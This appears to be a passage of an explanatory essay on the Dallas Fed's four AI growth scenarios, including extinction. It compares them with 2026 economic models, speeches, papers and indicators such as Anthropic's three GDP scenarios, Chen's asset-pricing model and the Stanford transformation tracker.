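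In the same talk, Jones treats the red and purple lines as a single gamble. He asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and the acceptable risk is one in three. When γ is 2, the acceptable risk drops to 2%, and when it is 3, to 0.5%. Jones finds the first answer absurd and the cautious ones closer to his own feelings, because people who are already comfortable gain little from another telephone and lose everything if they die. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, the acceptable risk would be one in four even when γ is 3, because AI would then save lives as well as endanger them. The results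 are too sensitive to these assumptions to show how much risk to accept, but they do show that an outcome shouldn't be dismissed just because it is unlikely.

### Whether this is a central bank's business

Jones's calculation supports spending money on safety, but it doesn't follow that a central bank should chart extinction, because a central bank can't do much about it. Changing interest rates will not make AI less dangerous. Jones suggests a very large tax on the chips that train AI models, with the revenue going to safety research, and international agreements that outsiders can verify. Those are matters for legislatures and diplomats. Barr points out that monetary policy cannot correct even lasting changes in the labour market.

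There is one way in which extinction could matter to a central bank. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors came to expect either explosive growth or extinction, financial markets would react in advance. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) rise. A textbook approximation is

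r = ρ + p + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's ordinary impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. With ρ at 1%, g at 1.9% and γ at 1, the rate is 2.9%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% raises it to 3.9%, and growth of 10% without any such risk raises it to 11%. A central bank that missed a change of this size would keep its own rate too low and cause inflation.

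This is a better reason than any in the Dallas Fed article for central bank economists to think about both extremes. But it would justify studying interest rates and investors' beliefs, neither of which appears on the chart. The economics blog Money and Banking listed what the Fed needs to learn about AI, including which indicators would reveal the economy's path and how far policymakers can still trust their usual guides.

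Barr's own scenarios are more useful to policymakers. He described two in a May 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Barr 2025), six weeks before the Dallas Fed article, and added a third in a February 2026 speech.

| Outcome | Wynne and Derr, June 2025 | Barr, May 2025 | Barr, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads gradually | Green line | Yes | Yes |
| AI transforms the economy | Red line | Yes | Yes, as a "jobless boom" |
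| AI stalls or the boom collapses | No | Only as a plateau within the gradual scenario | Yes |
| Human extinction | Purple line | No | No |

Neither speech includes an extinction scenario. The worst outcome for people in Barr's scenarios is mass unemployment, in a richer society that has to decide how to share the gains. He defends using scenarios in general, saying they help to organise thinking about an uncertain future. He is the most senior named official to do so in this dispute, but he does not defend the purple line.

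Barr's scenarios also cast doubt on how cautious the green line is. In his gradual scenario, productivity grows at least as fast as it did in the boom of the late 1990s. A boost that is "modest and fades over time" belongs to his third scenario, in which AI disappoints. Wynne and Derr's preferred line looks closer to that third scenario than to the gradual one.

The third scenario is also the outcome that Reid found missing. Barr suggests that progress could stall for lack of training data, electricity or capital, or that investment could stop abruptly. The main danger would then be to the financial system rather than to jobs, as when railway companies failed in the 1890s and when telecommunications firms overbuilt fibre-optic cable around 2000. Central banks can address that danger by supervising banks, lending in a panic and cutting interest rates in a slump, so a line showing a failed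 boom would have been more useful to the Federal Reserve than one showing human extinction.

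## What the models and data of 2026 say about the four lines

By mid-2026 AI had clearly affected investment and prices but had hardly affected productivity, and the orange and green lines differ only in productivity growth. Several new models also made the more extreme outcomes easier to examine by showing what an economic explosion would require, but they still rely on assumptions about how fast AI spreads and how likely a catastrophe is.

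### The trend and the modest boost

Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, found that spending on data centre buildings and the chips inside them had risen sharply, and they expected it to rise further. AI model companies already produced a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Memory chips and software had both become more expensive, in software's case perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. These price increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

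None of this shows that AI has made workers more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre is later put to good use. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting effects are likely, because AI has the features of a general purpose technology.

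Growth statistics may never separate the orange and green lines. If productivity growth typically strays from its average by one percentage point in any given year, its ten-year average strays by about 0.3 points, as much as the whole boost Wynne and Derr expect. Halving that error would take 40 years of data, but their boost lasts only ten. A better approach is to measure how much work people do with AI and how much it helps them, and then add up the gains.

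### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues add up the gains in this way. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to about 14% of the work in the American economy, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Their three scenarios differ mainly in how far these numbers rise by the start of 2030. The dollar figures come from the page that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

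| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
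| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, people do 12% of all work with AI and become 57% more productive at it, or 0.45 on the model's logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.45 and by labour's 60% share of income gives a gain of about 3%. Firms respond by investing, which makes the capital stock nearly 14% larger and provides most of the remaining gain in GDP.

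The modest scenario resembles the green line. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for five years would put output 1.5% above its old path, close to the scenario's 1.6%. But the two start from different baselines. Korinek and colleagues assume that GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI, with about a third of a point coming from a growing labour force. That leaves roughly 1.7% per worker, below the orange line's 1.9%. If the population grows as fast as the labour force, GDP per capita in the modest scenario rises by about 12% in six years, the same as on the orange line. On these assumptions, the economy needs a small gain from AI just to stay on its historical trend.

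The extreme scenario is the closest to the red line. With about 345 million Americans, GDP of $44.4 trillion comes to nearly $129,000 per person. If growth continued at the same rate, GDP per capita would reach $500,000, the figure Huxiu reports for the red line, in about 2039. The scenarios also barely diverge until after 2027, the year the Dallas Fed's extreme lines leave the trend. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, because they model only office and professional work and leave out advances in robots.

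They also find that explosive growth would not necessarily make everyone richer. In the extreme scenario, capital owners' income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while workers' total income is only 0.5% higher. Also compared with no AI, wages are 11.5% lower in the occupations that AI affects and about a third higher in all others, such as construction and nursing support. Transferring about 9% of GDP to the people made worse off would fully compensate them, but transfers of that size have never been made in response to a new technology.

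The 32.4% figure depends on how easily firms can build more machines and data centres, falling to 21% if capital is hard to expand and rising to 43% if it can expand without limit. The scenarios carry no probabilities, and outside economists who read a draft disagreed about which were realistic. According to Anthropic, some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already in the data. A survey of American adults gives some idea of public expectations. When Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through the model, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

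### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, who had shared the Dallas Fed's chart a year earlier, used the extreme scenario in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He told the audience of economists and officials that "the singularity is here", according to the text he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that he also said American GDP could rise from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 if AI continued to progress, and that growth on that scale would require new industries.

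The increase of nearly 50% includes growth that would happen anyway. Without AI, GDP in the model would reach about $33.5 trillion, so AI's contribution is the 32% increase over that level. 凤凰网's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) presented the conditional scenario as Anthropic's prediction and mistook the 15.4% growth rate for the total amount AI would add to GDP.

Clark's singularity also differs from the one on the Dallas Fed's chart. In *Import AI 480*, Clark defines it as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results, which could happen while GDP keeps growing at 2%. The red line depends on the kind of singularity Nordhaus tested for, in which economic growth accelerates sharply.

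### Why rapid progress in AI might not bring 10% growth

Moll and Imas agree with Clark about the technology and think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. But they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast.

One obstacle on their list is that spending may shift away from automated goods. Suppose half of all spending goes to an automated sector that grows by 20% a year, and half to a sector that still needs people and grows by 1%. Overall growth is roughly the average of the two rates weighted by spending, or 10.5%. If the automated sector's share of spending falls to a fifth, overall growth drops to 4.8%, even though the automated sector still grows by 20%.

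The sector that still needs people could remain large for several reasons. Some jobs are too messy to automate completely, and a job that is 90% automated still needs a worker. Customers want some services to come from a human. Land, energy and other physical inputs remain scarce however good software gets. Moll and Imas therefore argue that better AI is not the same as adding millions of workers to the economy. They also doubt that AI will automate research so thoroughly that technology grows explosively, which is another condition for double-digit growth.

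They suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings. Clark, for example, reports in his lecture that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Software is one of the easiest kinds of work to automate, so this is weak evidence about hospitals or building sites.

Moll and Imas have bet money that growth in US GDP per capita will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would lose if the extreme scenario came true. But winning would be only weak evidence for their baseline, because they would win whether growth was 2% or 12%.

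Two of the most carefully argued views of 2026 fall between the green and red lines of the Dallas Fed's chart, which has no line for growth near 4–5%. If GDP per capita grew by 4.5% a year from 2027 to 2041 and then at the trend rate, it would rise from $65,000 in 2024 to about $155,000 in 2050, about 46% above the $106,000 on the orange trend line. Anthropic's substantial scenario would also lead into this gap if its growth continued.

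### Mathematics and the hope for cheaper ideas

Wynne and Derr thought AI might raise growth permanently if it made ideas easier to find, but in June 2025 they had little evidence beyond AlphaFold and press reports. The evidence is now much stronger. In his IMF lecture, Clark listed long-standing mathematical problems for which people had used AI to propose solutions, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Clark also describes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence found a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof was verified with the proof-checking program Lean.

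These results show that AI can produce new ideas in at least one field where human experts had been stuck for years, but not that it can do so equally well in the fields that matter most for GDP. Mathematics needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a new drug needs trials and a new battery has to survive years of charging. This physical work could remain slow even if the thinking took AI almost no time. But it may get faster too, since Clark reports that AI systems increasingly run laboratory equipment and that drugs designed largely by AI are already in trials.

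Korinek and colleagues quantify this limit. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the growth of the stock of ideas only from 1.67% to 2.02% a year by 2030, leaving the stock just 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been. A one-time increase in research effort would not speed up growth permanently either, because the model assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find.

These estimates may be too low. The model leaves out some of the ways better AI leads to more automated research, so it cannot produce a curve that turns vertical. Korinek and colleagues call its estimate of the effect on innovation a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reader told them it might be too low. The mathematical results support that criticism, but they can't be used to predict how quickly experiments and factories will follow.

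### A second chart with an extinction line

Anthropic's model has no counterpart to the purple line. Gizmodo pointed out this omission and contrasted it with a post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, do include extinction. They belong to a school of "post-growth" economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. Their chart resembles the Dallas Fed's, but it shows GDP per capita for the whole world. A dashed line continues the trend of 1950–2024, and five coloured lines run from 2025 to 2050. Each comes from a different study, and they carry the labels "Intelligence explosion", "Baseline AGI", "Widespread adoption", "Modest growth" and "Human extinction". (AGI, artificial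 general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.)

To draw the lines, O'Neill and colleagues calculated the average yearly growth rate implied by each study and applied it relative to the trend. This improves on the Dallas Fed's red line because a reader can look up the study and dispute its growth rate. The method works less well for extinction. The study behind that line argues that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone, which doesn't imply a growth rate. A constant rate of decline also never reaches zero. If world income halved every year for 25 years, about one part in 33 million would be left. A line that reaches zero needs an assumed date and a sudden drop, as the purple line does.

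According to O'Neill and colleagues, the estimates differ so much because AI researchers tend to expect AGI, while most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. So the distance between the lines reflects disagreement about the technology as well as its economic effects. O'Neill and colleagues also expect the explosive growth shown by the highest lines to consume so much energy and material that it could be catastrophic for the environment.

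### Putting a price on a singularity

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) attaches probabilities to both extremes. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline. The paper models investors who worry that a singularity would make them poorer even as society gets richer. Shares in AI companies would do well in that event, so investors pay extra for them, much as they would for insurance.

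One row of the results assumes a 1% chance of a singularity each year and a 5% chance that it causes extinction. Each year then has three possible outcomes:

- With a probability of 99%, nothing unusual happens, and consumption and dividends grow by 2%.
- With a probability of 0.95%, a singularity occurs and people survive. Total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less.
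- With a probability of 0.05%, everyone dies.

After a singularity that people survive, the household is poorer and values an extra dollar about 3.16 times as much as before (0.75 to the power of −4). Dividends from companies outside AI rise by 20%, a factor of 1.2. The price that investors pay for each dollar of these dividends follows from

A = 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.0095 × 3.16 × 1.2) ≈ 0.928

price ÷ dividend = A ÷ (1 − A) ≈ 12.9

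The factor 0.905 reflects impatience and ordinary growth. Extinction adds nothing to the sum because nobody would be left to collect a dividend. AI companies' dividends more than triple after the first singularity, so investors pay far more for their shares, 24.8 times the dividend. Without the risk of extinction, the two figures would be 13.3 and 26.5.

In Chen's model, the same event can lead to either the red line or the purple line, which the Dallas Fed's chart can't show. The model also shows how average consumption can jump while the typical household loses. But the 1%, the 5% and the size of the jump are all assumptions. High prices for AI shares are consistent with the model, but they don't show that investors expect a singularity, and Chen acknowledges that rising earnings explain part of the recent increase. The agents also repeated the purple line's mistake by setting consumption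 after extinction to zero, when it should be undefined, as Chen notes in his preface.

### Indicators that could tell the lines apart

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve indicators of an approaching economic transformation. In its update of 1 July 2026, the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
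| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity and output per hour; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy use |
| Contradictory | None |

The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound. For each indicator, the lab simulates readings that stay around the 2010 level, and calls the actual reading strong if it exceeds 95% of the simulations. An indicator that was already rising before generative AI can therefore be rated strong just because it kept rising, as both of these did. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as at least mild evidence, so two or three of the twelve indicators should reach that level by chance.

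Capital's share along supply chains is a more specific test of the red line. It is the share of a product's price that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, counting all the product's suppliers. A share of 100% would mean machines were making machines without paid human labour, which is how the simplest models produce explosive growth. In electronics, the share is flat or slightly falling.

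The share of work that people do with AI could provide an earlier signal. The adoption curves in Anthropic's model imply that this share would rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 3% by mid-2028 in the modest scenario, 5% in the substantial one and 12% in the extreme one. Surveys could detect a difference that large before it was clear in GDP. But the measurements need to improve first, because the starting figure relies partly on how people use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and a firm that says it uses AI may use it for very few tasks.

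Economic data are much less useful for the purple line. Real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, so we can't tell from a rise which one they expect. In Chen's example, adding the 5% risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares from 2.0 to 1.9 times that of other shares, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Evidence about extinction has to come from studying AI systems, including what they can do and whether people can keep control of them.
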